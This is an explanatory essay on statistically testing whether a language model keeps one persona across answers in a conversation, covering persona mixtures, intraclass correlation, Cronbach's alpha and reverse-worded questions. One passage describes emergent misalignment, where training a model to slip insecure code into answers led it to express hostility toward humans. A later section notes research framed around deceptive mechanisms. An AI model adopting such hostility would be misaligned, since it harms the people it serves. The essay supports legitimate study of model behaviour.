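# Do a language model's answers within one conversation hang together? Testing for persona commitment

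## Why ask a model many questions in one conversation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People ask these chatbots for opinions, such as which joke is funnier, which investment is wiser, or whether the chatbot would object to its own shutdown. When researchers ask such a question many times, each time in a new conversation, the answers often differ. Different characters may be answering in different conversations, or a single character may be answering with some randomness. One proposed test asks many questions in one conversation, repeats that conversation many times, and checks whether the answer to one question predicts the answers to the others. The test looks for signs of persona commitment, which means that one character governs all the answers in a conversation.

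### How a model produces an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

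A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces the next word. In a chat, this includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, so the context grows with each message. A run is one sampled conversation, from an empty history to the model's last answer. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains none of the model's earlier answers. Asking the same question in a hundred fresh contexts therefore produces a hundred answers that don't influence one another.

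A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the raw score (the "logit") that the model gives to token i, and τ is the temperature. Near zero, the token with the highest score wins every time. At very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely. Take a model that must reply with the single letter A or B and replies A 70% of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the share of A to about 84%; doubling it lowers the share to about 60%. So a 70% share always belongs to a model at some particular temperature, and a researcher who sets the temperature to zero will see a unanimous A and no split at all.

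### Three readings of a 70% choice

Suppose we ask a model whether to put money in a savings account (option A) or in shares (option B), and it picks A in 70% of fresh contexts.

Perhaps the model answers as one persona, a character with stable traits, values and opinions, and that persona mildly prefers savings. The 30% of contrary answers would then be within-persona randomness, the variation that remains when the persona stays the same. Most work on model preferences adopts this reading. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes, sampled the answers independently, and turned the shares into utilities, numerical scores for how much a model values each outcome. Their method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve, and the further apart two curves are, the more often the model chooses the outcome with the higher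 utility. A 70% share becomes a gap of about half a standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster go further and treat the logits as the utilities.

Or the model may be a persona mixture, in which different personas govern different conversations, each with some probability. A cautious persona that always picks savings might appear in 70% of conversations and a bold one that always picks shares in the other 30%, so neither persona has a mild preference.

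The split could also be noise with no preference behind it. Choosing at random would give 50%, but a habit of naming the first option, or the letter A, can shift that figure. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), several small models asked to choose between hotel rooms kept selecting the first room, whatever its view or price.

Repeating the savings question in fresh contexts cannot distinguish between these three readings. Under each one, every fresh context gives A with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so the number of A's in n conversations follows the same binomial distribution. Ten thousand repeats would estimate the share of A's to within about one percentage point but provide no evidence about its cause. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the most probable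 answers of nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) settle quickly under repeated sampling. This makes the share easier to estimate, but all three readings predict it.

Economists face a version of this problem with people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two sources of random choice: people differ from one another, and the same person chooses differently when facing the same problem again. Researchers can go back to the same person, but nothing guarantees that a model in a fresh context will answer as the same character. Reusens and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that each answer was an independent draw from a single distribution. They attributed the variability to sampling noise and therefore rejected the statistical model that economists use for a population with differing tastes.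 Their assumption may well be right for their hotel-room study, but their data could not test it.

### What other questions add

Asking many different questions helps somewhat, even in separate conversations. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items, on four topics, while varying the order, wording and labels of the options. Choices produced by a single ranking plus independent noise should follow a rule: if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X should beat Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this rule far more than such noise allows. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an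 old woman, yet it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted choices between unseen pairs better than one ranking did. On the car dilemmas the effective number of rankings ran from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. This is real evidence against the simplest form of the graded-preference reading, at least for models of that size. (Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that cycles of preference became rare in the largest models they tested.)

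It is weaker evidence for personas, because several models also needed more than one ranking for plain facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in the dominant one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a character. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Their statistical model draws a new ranking for every comparison, so it leaves open whether the ranking behind one answer would govern the next answer in the same conversation.

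To find that out, we have to ask the next question in the same run. Suppose the question after the savings one asks the model to choose between a permanent job (A) and a post at a start-up (B), and the model again picks the cautious option in 70% of fresh contexts. If the cautious character always answers A and the bold one always answers B, both answers are A in 70% of runs. If the two answers are independent, both are A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs. If each persona only leans towards one answer, the share falls between these two figures. The middle row below assumes a cautious persona, present in 75% of runs, that picks A 90% of the time, and a bold one that picks A 10% of the time.

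| What produces the answers | Both A | One of each | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two personas that never waver | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Two personas that lean | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Independent answers | 49% | 42% | 9% |

Each question has the same 70% rate in every row. The rows differ only in how the answers combine, which a correlation computed over many runs measures.

This pair of questions can't distinguish a graded preference from a tilted coin, meaning a habit of answering A, because both produce the bottom row of the table. Swapping the options can. If savings becomes option B, a preference for savings lowers the share of A answers to 30%, while a habit of answering A keeps it at 70%. A more serious problem is that the model gives its second answer with the first already in the context. A tendency to agree with earlier text could therefore produce the high correlation in the top row,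 which a persona mixture also predicts, without any persona.

### Where the idea of a persona mixture comes from

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, a post arguing that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, is more like a law of physics than a person. The same law of physics can govern how a scene unfolds whether it contains people or only rocks. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict text can continue the text with whatever characters it implies so far. *Simulators* calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and says that "none of these simulacra are the algorithm itself". A character can disappear when the scene changes, and the same model will just as readily produce one with the opposite goals.

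Shanahan and colleagues developed the view for chatbots in 2023, mainly with models in mind that had not been trained as assistants. They compare such a system to an improvising actor. It holds a distribution over characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on, as a player of twenty questions might answer without having picked an object. In the mixture in the table, by contrast, each run has its character from the start. On the improvising account, the model may have no settled character at the first question and a fairly definite one by the tenth.

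*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah), published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the most developed account of personas in today's assistants. On its account, a model learns to predict a vast body of text during pre-training, and to do that well it must learn to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear there. During post-training, developers adjust the model so that a character labelled "the Assistant" gives the replies they want. Each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, and hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight. Researchers have found that training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it express hostility to humans on unrelated subjects, a result they call emergent misalignment. On this account, the training raised the odds that the Assistant is malicious.

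On this view, training still leaves a distribution over Assistants, so chance and the context of a conversation both affect which one appears in a given run. This is the persona mixture as a general account of how assistants work.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts, or that it accounts for everything a model does. Post-training can teach abilities that no earlier persona had, and models sometimes drop out of character or play the character badly. One of their examples is a problem for any test that expects a persona to keep answers consistent. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its reasoning, said no in its reply, and then corrected itself. The researchers guess that the model was combining contradictory ideas of the Assistant, one who answers no to apparent trick questions and one who knows arithmetic.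 Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, adds that longer post-training might make future models less persona-like.

In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite experimental results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to fit. One of the post's authors replied that the code in those experiments looked malicious, which the commenter disputed. Still, the commenter seems right that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations after the fact. Correlated answers within a run could be one such prediction, but only a loose one, because the persona selection model as stated doesn't specify how wide a distribution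 of personas remains after post-training. If post-training has narrowed it so far that nearly the same Assistant appears every time, there would be almost no correlation to find.

### What depends on the answer

Developers have begun to act on what models say they want. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 commitments to interview each model before retiring it and publish the answers, as well as the ability of some Claude models to end distressing conversations. A retirement interview is one conversation, or at most a few. If the model has a single persona with a graded preference, an interview of many questions gives a fair but noisy picture of it. But if one persona appears in 70% of conversations and another in 30%, the same interview could give a full and consistent account of the persona that is absent from most conversations.

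This also matters when a model acts for someone. Suppose a model makes ten financial decisions in one run, each with a 70% chance of the cautious option. If the decisions are independent, all ten will be bold in about six runs in a million, but if each run follows one of the two unwavering personas, this will happen in three runs out of ten. The average across all runs is 70% cautious choices in both cases. Chawla and colleagues note that each user receives only one draw, so a model can look stable in aggregate while individual conversations differ. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had twenty models carry out the tasks they chose, notes another risk, that an agent without stable preferences may accept a series of trades that together guarantee it a loss.

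Personas are only one reason why a stated preference may fail to generalise. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) placed the same forced choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. The rates at which five models traded one outcome against another (for example, lives in one region against lives in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. We cannot tell from the shift alone whether a different persona answered in each setting or one persona adapted to its readers. Hung kept the outcomes and the models fixed and changed only the format of the prompt. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished the models depended on the particular combination of model, format and outcome. A researcher who finds that a model "prefers" something in 70% of fresh contexts should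 therefore first check that the figure holds when the wording and task change. Even if it does, it is an average over runs and does not show whether any single conversation contains a speaker with that preference.

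## How is the test run, and what does each explanation predict?

### One row for every run

The researcher first writes a list of questions on which the suspected personas should disagree. If one persona might be cautious and another bold, the questions could cover savings, jobs, mountain routes and medical treatments. The researcher asks each question several times, each time in a fresh context, and keeps only the questions that get different answers, because an answer that never varies can't correlate with anything. The researcher then asks all the remaining questions in one conversation and repeats that conversation as many times as the budget allows.

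The researcher records the answers in a table with one row per run and one column per question. A cell holds 1 if the model chose the cautious option and 0 if it chose the bold one, and the researcher should set this scoring before seeing any answers. Each column's average is the share of cautious answers to that question. To learn whether runs that were cautious about savings were also cautious about jobs, the researcher has to compare those two columns row by row.

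Every run should use the same settings. If half the runs used temperature 0.5 and half used temperature 2, the 70% share from the earlier example would become 84% in the first half and 60% in the second. Answers to two such questions would then correlate at about 0.07 across all the runs, even though one persona gave every answer independently. Varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, could have a larger effect.

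*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is one of the few studies that correlate answers over many runs of the same model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them a task in the same conversation, with about 54 runs for each model and task. Stated intentions and behavior correlated at 0.40 on average across tasks on risk, honesty and giving in to social pressure. But the runs combined three temperatures with several system prompts, so some of that correlation may come from differences in these settings.

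### Why a persona mixture makes answers correlate

*R²A* (2026), which builds on the persona selection model, writes a model's output as a mixture. With a finite number of personas, the formula is

P(answers) = Σ_z q(z) · P(answers | z)

where q(z) is the probability that persona z governs the run and P(answers | z) is the probability that this persona gives those answers. The formula describes behavior and does not require the model to contain a separate part that picks a persona.

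Let X₁ and X₂ be the answers to two questions in one run, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let Z be the persona of that run, and let p₁(Z) and p₂(Z) be its probabilities of saying yes to the two questions. Suppose for now that once the persona is fixed, the two answers are independent. A persona then says yes to both with probability p₁(Z)·p₂(Z). Write E for the average over personas, weighted by how often each appears. Over many runs,

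P(X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1) = E[p₁(Z)·p₂(Z)]

The overall shares of yes answers are E[p₁(Z)] and E[p₂(Z)]. The covariance of two yes-or-no answers is the probability of two yeses minus the product of the separate shares, so

Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[p₁(Z)·p₂(Z)] − E[p₁(Z)]·E[p₂(Z)] = Cov(p₁(Z), p₂(Z))

The covariance of the answers equals the covariance of the personas' answer probabilities, so randomness within a persona doesn't affect it. That randomness does make each answer more variable, which lowers the correlation (the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations).

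Now take two equally likely personas. One says yes to every question with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the overall share of yeses is 50%. The chance of two yeses is

½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

Independent answers would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the covariance is 0.16. A yes-or-no answer with a 50% share has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

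The effect grows when we add up many answers. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Ten questions have 45 pairs, so the variance of the number of yeses is 10 × 0.25 + 2 × 45 × 0.16 = 16.9, compared with 2.5 if the answers were independent. A plot of the totals shows the difference. About 66% of runs with independent answers contain four, five or six yeses, but only about 1% of runs from the two personas do, since most of these have nearly all yeses or nearly all noes.

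Two humps in such a plot suggest two distinct personas, but the covariance alone does not, because a model whose runs range smoothly from very cautious to very bold can have the same covariance without having distinct personas.

The derivation assumed that answers are independent once the persona is fixed. In a real chat, any effect of the first answer on the second adds a term to the covariance:

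Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(p₁(Z), p₂(Z)) + E[Cov(X₁, X₂ | Z)]

Here p₂(Z) is the persona's chance of answering yes to the second question, averaged over its answers to the first. The table of answers gives only the sum of the two terms.

### Intraclass correlation and Cronbach's alpha

With more than two questions, a researcher needs one number for the whole table. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between runs. In the two-persona example the personas' probabilities have a variance of 0.16 and each answer has a total variance of 0.25, so the intraclass correlation is 0.64, the same as the correlation between any two questions. To estimate it from data with k answers per run, use

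ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW)

MSB, the mean square between runs, is k times the variance of the runs' averages. MSW, the mean square within runs, is the average variance of the answers inside a run. If some questions get more yeses than others, the researcher should first subtract each question's average from its answers, or the differences between questions will count as noise within runs.

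*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) applies this formula to personas assigned in the prompt, with three samples of writing from each. The intraclass correlation, averaged over seven features of the writing, ranged from 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.505 for Qwen3-4B, so the assigned persona accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the first model and half in the second. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) separates the variation in a similar way for GPT-5-mini by asking the same persona the same questions again. In both studies, the researchers could group the answers by persona because they had chosen the personas. In the test for persona commitment, nobody knows which persona is present, so the researcher groups the answers by run instead.

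Psychologists more often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a set of questions hangs together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total)

For the two personas and ten questions, this gives an alpha of 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/16.9), or about 0.95. Independent answers give an alpha of zero. When the questions have equal variances, alpha also equals k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of questions. For a given positive r, alpha rises with the number of questions, k. An average correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.53 with ten questions and 0.92 with a hundred. A high alpha on a long questionnaire can therefore mislead, because the link between any two answers may still be weak.

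Alpha depends on how answers to different questions go together, so a model can match the share of people giving each answer and still get alpha wrong. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models to imitate people who had answered large surveys. On a European survey of values, a Qwen model trained on isolated questions missed the human alphas by 0.36 to 0.49 on average. A version given each respondent's earlier answers missed them by 0.08 to 0.10, although it usually matched the shares for single questions less well. The improvement came from training the model to use the answers in its context, without a persona chosen in advance.

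A persona fixed in advance can also produce a respectable alpha. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes 500 artificial respondents, each with a hidden set of numbers that shapes all its answers. The researchers gave every respondent the same questionnaires twice and changed only the random draw of each answer. Scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average, and the alphas were similar to those of short personality questionnaires for people. This setup is close to the persona mixture in the derivation, except that the researchers could test the same persona twice, which they can't do with an ordinary chatbot.

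Alpha also doesn't measure how far apart the runs are. Ratings that differ by a tenth of a point can have the same alpha as ratings spread over the whole scale. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated respondents built from demographic details alone gave internally consistent answers that hardly distinguished one respondent from another. A researcher should report the variance of the answers next to alpha.

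### Is the correlation larger than chance?

Even independent answers will correlate a little by chance in a finite table. A permutation test measures how much. The researcher shuffles each column's answers between runs, separately from the other columns. Every question keeps its share of yeses, but the answers in a row now come from different conversations. The researcher then computes the variance of the total, and does this for, say, 9,999 shuffled tables. If 49 of them have a variance at least as large as the original table's, the p-value is (49 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.005.

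Shuffling doesn't change the variance of each question, so alpha rises and falls with the variance of the total and would give the same p-value. If the runs used several temperatures or system prompts, the researcher should shuffle only among runs with the same settings. A small p-value is evidence that the answers within a run are not independent, but it is not evidence of why.

How many runs does this take? For a single pair of questions, a common approximation is

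n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / r² ≈ 7.85 / r²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r. A correlation of 0.3 needs about 87 runs and a correlation of 0.1 about 785. With 54 runs, as in each cell of the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the smallest correlation that a researcher would detect this reliably is about 0.38.

Adding questions helps a great deal if they all concern the same trait. Ten questions that correlate at 0.1 give 45 pairs, and a rough calculation suggests that a few dozen runs would then be enough. But the number of runs still limits which personas appear. A persona that governs 2% of conversations has a 17% chance of never appearing in 87 runs, however many questions each run includes.

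### What a zero can mean

If the estimated correlation is near zero, the researcher should first check how precise the estimate is. With 100 runs, a 95% interval for one pair of questions extends about 0.2 in either direction, so a modest correlation could still exist.

If the interval is narrow and around zero, the simplest explanation is that each answer was a separate random draw, from either a coin toss or a graded preference. Drawing a new persona independently for every question would also give zero. In that case the model would have several personas but no commitment to any of them.

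But a perfectly committed model would also score zero if it always showed the same persona. If Z never changes, p₁(Z) and p₂(Z) are constants, and constants have no covariance. An assistant whose post-training had left only one character would therefore score zero. The test can detect commitment only when the persona varies between runs. People often run these tests on heavily trained assistants, so I think the easiest mistake to make with a null result is to read it as a lack of commitment.

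The questions may also miss the traits on which the personas differ. Cautious and bold personas might have the same taste in music, so questions about music wouldn't distinguish them. Traits can also vary independently across personas. If a model has four equally likely personas, covering every combination of cautious or bold with formal or casual, a question about savings won't correlate with a question about greetings, even if the model keeps the same persona for the whole run. Averaging the correlations can also let positive ones between some pairs of questions cancel negative ones between others. Repeating the permutation test with the sum of the squared correlations avoids this cancellation.

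One way to check the questions is to assign personas in the prompt and see whether the answers differ between personas. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms in separate conversations. The assigned level explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores, and differences between conversations with identical instructions explained 6.8%. Questions that separate assigned personas this well could detect a mixture of the same personas in the default model, but they might miss subtler ones.

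The correlation is also hard to estimate when answers hardly vary. At temperature zero every run should be the same, which leaves the correlation undefined (zero divided by zero). At ordinary temperatures a question may still get the same answer in 99 runs out of 100, and the estimate then depends on a single conversation. The correlation between two questions is also limited when their shares of yes answers differ. If one question gets 90% yeses and the other 50%, their correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if one persona governs each run completely.

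Such answers are common when the prompt specifies a persona. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 20 draws for the same persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Choosing questions that the model answers differently across fresh contexts reduces the problem, but then the results apply only to questions of that kind.

### Different models are not different runs

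Many studies report high alphas for language models, but most compare models with one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked each model 300 new questions about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated each question 30 times. The answers to 100 of the questions fell into five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93.

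Contreras calculated those alphas from each model's average answers, so the table had 25 rows, one per model. A high alpha there means that a model that reports more caution than other models on one question also does so on related questions. It doesn't measure whether one conversation with a model is more cautious than another, and the data couldn't be used to measure this, because Contreras asked every question in a fresh conversation. A model's seventh answer to one question and its seventh answer to another came from different conversations, so they should be uncorrelated whatever personas the model has.

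Answers can be correlated across different models without being correlated across the runs of any one model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one model answers yes to each question with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and both answer independently in every run. Neither has any correlation across its own runs, but if a researcher puts equal numbers of runs from both into one table, the correlation is 0.64, the same as in the example with two personas. Conversely, ten models that each contain both personas in equal parts would all average 50% on every question, so comparing their averages would not reveal the personas.

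Contreras also checked the self-reports against behavior. People rated samples of the models' replies, and across the 25 models these ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. Confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, which matches the formula above. Testing within one model has an advantage here, because runs are much easier to add than models. The weak correlation with behavior matters for both designs, because answers can agree closely with one another and still predict little about what a model does.

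The traits that distinguish models from each other may not distinguish runs of the same model. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance between models. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. Developers may well train these tendencies differently, but that is no reason to expect them to vary between two conversations with the same model.

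Researchers sometimes also use "consistency" to mean that a model gives similar ratings to all the questions about one trait. A model that rates itself 4 out of 5 on every question about sociability in every run is consistent in this sense, but its answers have zero covariance because they don't vary between runs. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that this consistency disappeared when they measured the probabilities eight models assigned to various replies to realistic requests. It also weakened when they reworded the questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. Models seem to recognize what a questionnaire is about and answer accordingly, so a test for persona commitment should include questions whose common theme is hard to spot.

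### Reverse-worded questions

A run can also have a habit that isn't a persona in any interesting sense, such as agreeing with whatever the question proposes. If every question is worded like "Would you choose the safer option?", a run that tends to say yes looks cautious. Reversing the wording of half the questions, for example to "Would you take the risk?", fixes this. A run with a cautious persona answers yes to the original wording and no to the reversed one, while a run that tends to agree answers yes to both.

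The table below compares four ways of answering, each with 50% yeses overall. The personas and the habits have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as before. The two correlations use the raw answers. The last column is the number of cautious answers to ten questions, five of them reversed.

| What governs the answers | Correlation, same wording | Correlation, opposite wording | Variance of the cautious total |
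|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin toss each time | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A new persona for each question | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One of two personas for the whole run | 0.64 | −0.64 | 16.9 |
| A habit of yes or of no for the whole run | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

In the bottom row, the habit adds cautious answers on half of the list and removes them on the other half, so the total varies less than it would with independent answers, and alpha falls to about −2. If all ten questions were worded the same way, the habit would give a variance of 16.9 and an alpha of 0.95, the same values as the personas.

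Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this reasoning to compare 56 models with large samples of people. They treat an answer as the sum of a trait, which changes direction when the wording does, a response bias, which does not, and noise. The covariance between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of question is then

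Cov(forward, reverse) = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

The correlation is negative when traits account for more of the differences between respondents than response bias does, and positive when bias accounts for more. On a 300-question personality inventory, the correlations across five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

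Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reversed questions. When few or no questions were reversed, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait. When half were reversed, the average correlation between questions fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The pattern held whether or not the models could see earlier questions and answers. Commercial models had less bias than open-weight ones, but still more than the average person.

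Models can still differ in more than their habits. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings of words from ten models, on scales such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. After they removed the ratings that models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low, stable differences in how models rated particular words made up 16.9% of the variance. Personality questionnaires may be a poor way to find what is distinctive about a model.

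Both studies compare models, and Meyer and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero, so neither measures how much response bias varies between runs of one model. The same method can be used to compare runs instead of models. A negative correlation between the forward and reversed halves of the list would rule out a habit of agreement as the main source of the correlation, but the model might still be reading its earlier answers and keeping its later ones consistent with their meaning.

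*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) is an older study that comes closest to the table with one row per run. It gave two personality questionnaires, 102 statements in all, to three OpenAI models about 400 times each. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements in every run, which made the analysis impossible for that model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answers to the longer questionnaire were clearly correlated within runs, but the correlated statements mostly had little in common. In both models, the main group of correlated statements consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored ones, which suggests that the wording mattered more than any trait.

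GPT-3.5 runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on sadistic cruelty, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people. Temperature varied between these runs, but further sets of runs at fixed temperatures produced no sensible grouping either. In these two models, the answers within a run were related, but not in a way that resembled any recognizable character. Today's models may behave differently.

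## Can a model be committed to something it has not written down?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues considered what happens when a chatbot plays the first role. A person would pick an object, such as a teapot, and answer every question with it in mind. The chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, which it can do without picking an object. When the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which wouldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start.

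Shanahan and colleagues compare the object to a character that the chatbot never settles on in advance. The derivation of the persona mixture assumed instead that every run has its persona Z before the first answer. An ordinary language model would need somewhere to keep a choice it hasn't written down for that to be true.

### Identical text, identical state

Suppose a researcher starts two runs of the same model with the same opening text, which ends with the question about savings and shares. In each run, the model converts the text into a large set of numbers, its internal state, and uses them to compute a score for every possible next token. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the states, scores and probabilities are identical in both runs. The software then draws a token from those probabilities. If it draws A in one run and B in the other, the runs differ for the first time.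 The software adds each token to its run's text, and the model computes its later states from two different texts.

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, write this as

State_t = f(X₁, …, X_t)

where X₁ to X_t are all the tokens so far, including the model's own. Anyone who knows the text could compute the state, so the state contains no information about the run that the text lacks. Before the first answer, then, no run can have a cautious persona while another has a bold one. The model may be divided 70 to 30 between cautious and bold continuations, but it is divided in the same way in every run.

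Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, looked for other places where a chatbot could store a private choice. A model's parameters are the same for all users and don't change during a conversation. The key-value cache looks more promising, because the server uses it to store intermediate results for each conversation. But the server could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, so it holds nothing extra either. Some products also keep notes about a user from one chat to the next, but they typically supply these notes to the model as text. (A researcher should turn such features off, because they can carry information between conversations that are supposed to be fresh.)

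The random number generator is a subtler candidate. If the software starts it from a known number, called a seed, the whole conversation is settled in advance, including any choice the model later announces. Jahrens and Martinetz argue that this isn't a decision in any useful sense, because changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" could change the announced choice, even with the same seed. A person who had already chosen rock would say rock to either question.

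The argument depends on the runs being the same at the start. A provider might insert the current time into the system prompt or send some conversations to a different version of the model. Either could produce real differences between runs before any answer. Rounding can also differ slightly between computations on a busy server, but it is hard to see how such small differences could carry a persona from one question to the next.

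Jahrens and Martinetz go further and conclude that current models cannot think, but this follows only because they define a thought as hidden information that the visible text doesn't determine. A model that thinks of seven whenever someone asks it to think of a number has settled on seven in an ordinary sense. Similarly, a model can have a firm persona before it says anything, as long as the persona is the same in every run. The argument only rules out a persona that differs between runs whose text so far is identical.

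### Removing the earlier answers removes the correlation

Now suppose the researcher asks two questions but keeps the first answer out of the context when asking the second. As before, X₁ and X₂ are the two answers. Let c be the text before the second one. Because c doesn't contain the first answer, it is the same in every run. The model computes its probabilities from c alone, so

P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1) = P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 0) = P(X₂ = 1 | c)

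The chance of two yeses is then P(X₁ = 1) · P(X₂ = 1), and the covariance is zero. The same holds for any number of questions. The answers would still be independent even if the model had a hundred vivid personas available.

This changes how to read the earlier formula, which split the covariance into a term for differences between personas and a term for the effect of one answer on the next. If Z is a persona fixed before the first answer, it is the same in all runs with the same opening text, so the first term is zero. Any correlation has to come from the second term, so the model has to read its earlier answers. For example, if two equally likely personas say yes with probability 0.9 and 0.1, the second answer is yes in 82% of the runs whose first answer was yes and in 18% of the others. A standard model can produce these figures, but only by adjusting its chance of a second yes based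 on its first answer.

It also limits how much a run can have settled early. After one answer of A or B, the runs can be in only two states, and after ten such answers, at most 1,024. If a model takes on one of many detailed personas, it must do so gradually as the text grows.

Two mistakes could leave some correlation even when the researcher thinks they have removed the answers. One is to delete the letter A or B but leave the sentence around it. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could encode its object in the visible dialogue, and something similar could happen by accident. A bold answer may come with an exclamation mark, which may make another bold answer more likely. The researcher therefore has to remove the whole reply or replace it with wording that is the same in every run. The other mistake is to restart the random number generator from the same seed before every question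 in a run. The same random number could then decide every answer, and the answers would correlate even though the model had seen none of them.

### What happens when a model chooses in secret

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each conversation opened with a list of ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only with the word DONE. Shkolnikov's software filled in the DONE reply and the model's answers to a few yes-or-no questions, so that every run had the same text. The software then asked which option the model had chosen and recorded the probability of each of the ten possible replies.

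The models spread the probability over the ten options. In a second version, the system prompt named one option as the secret choice, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the number behind the option instead of its position in the list, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases. In a third version, the software sampled a choice from the model and added it to the conversation. When the software asked again, the model favored the same option about 99% of the time.

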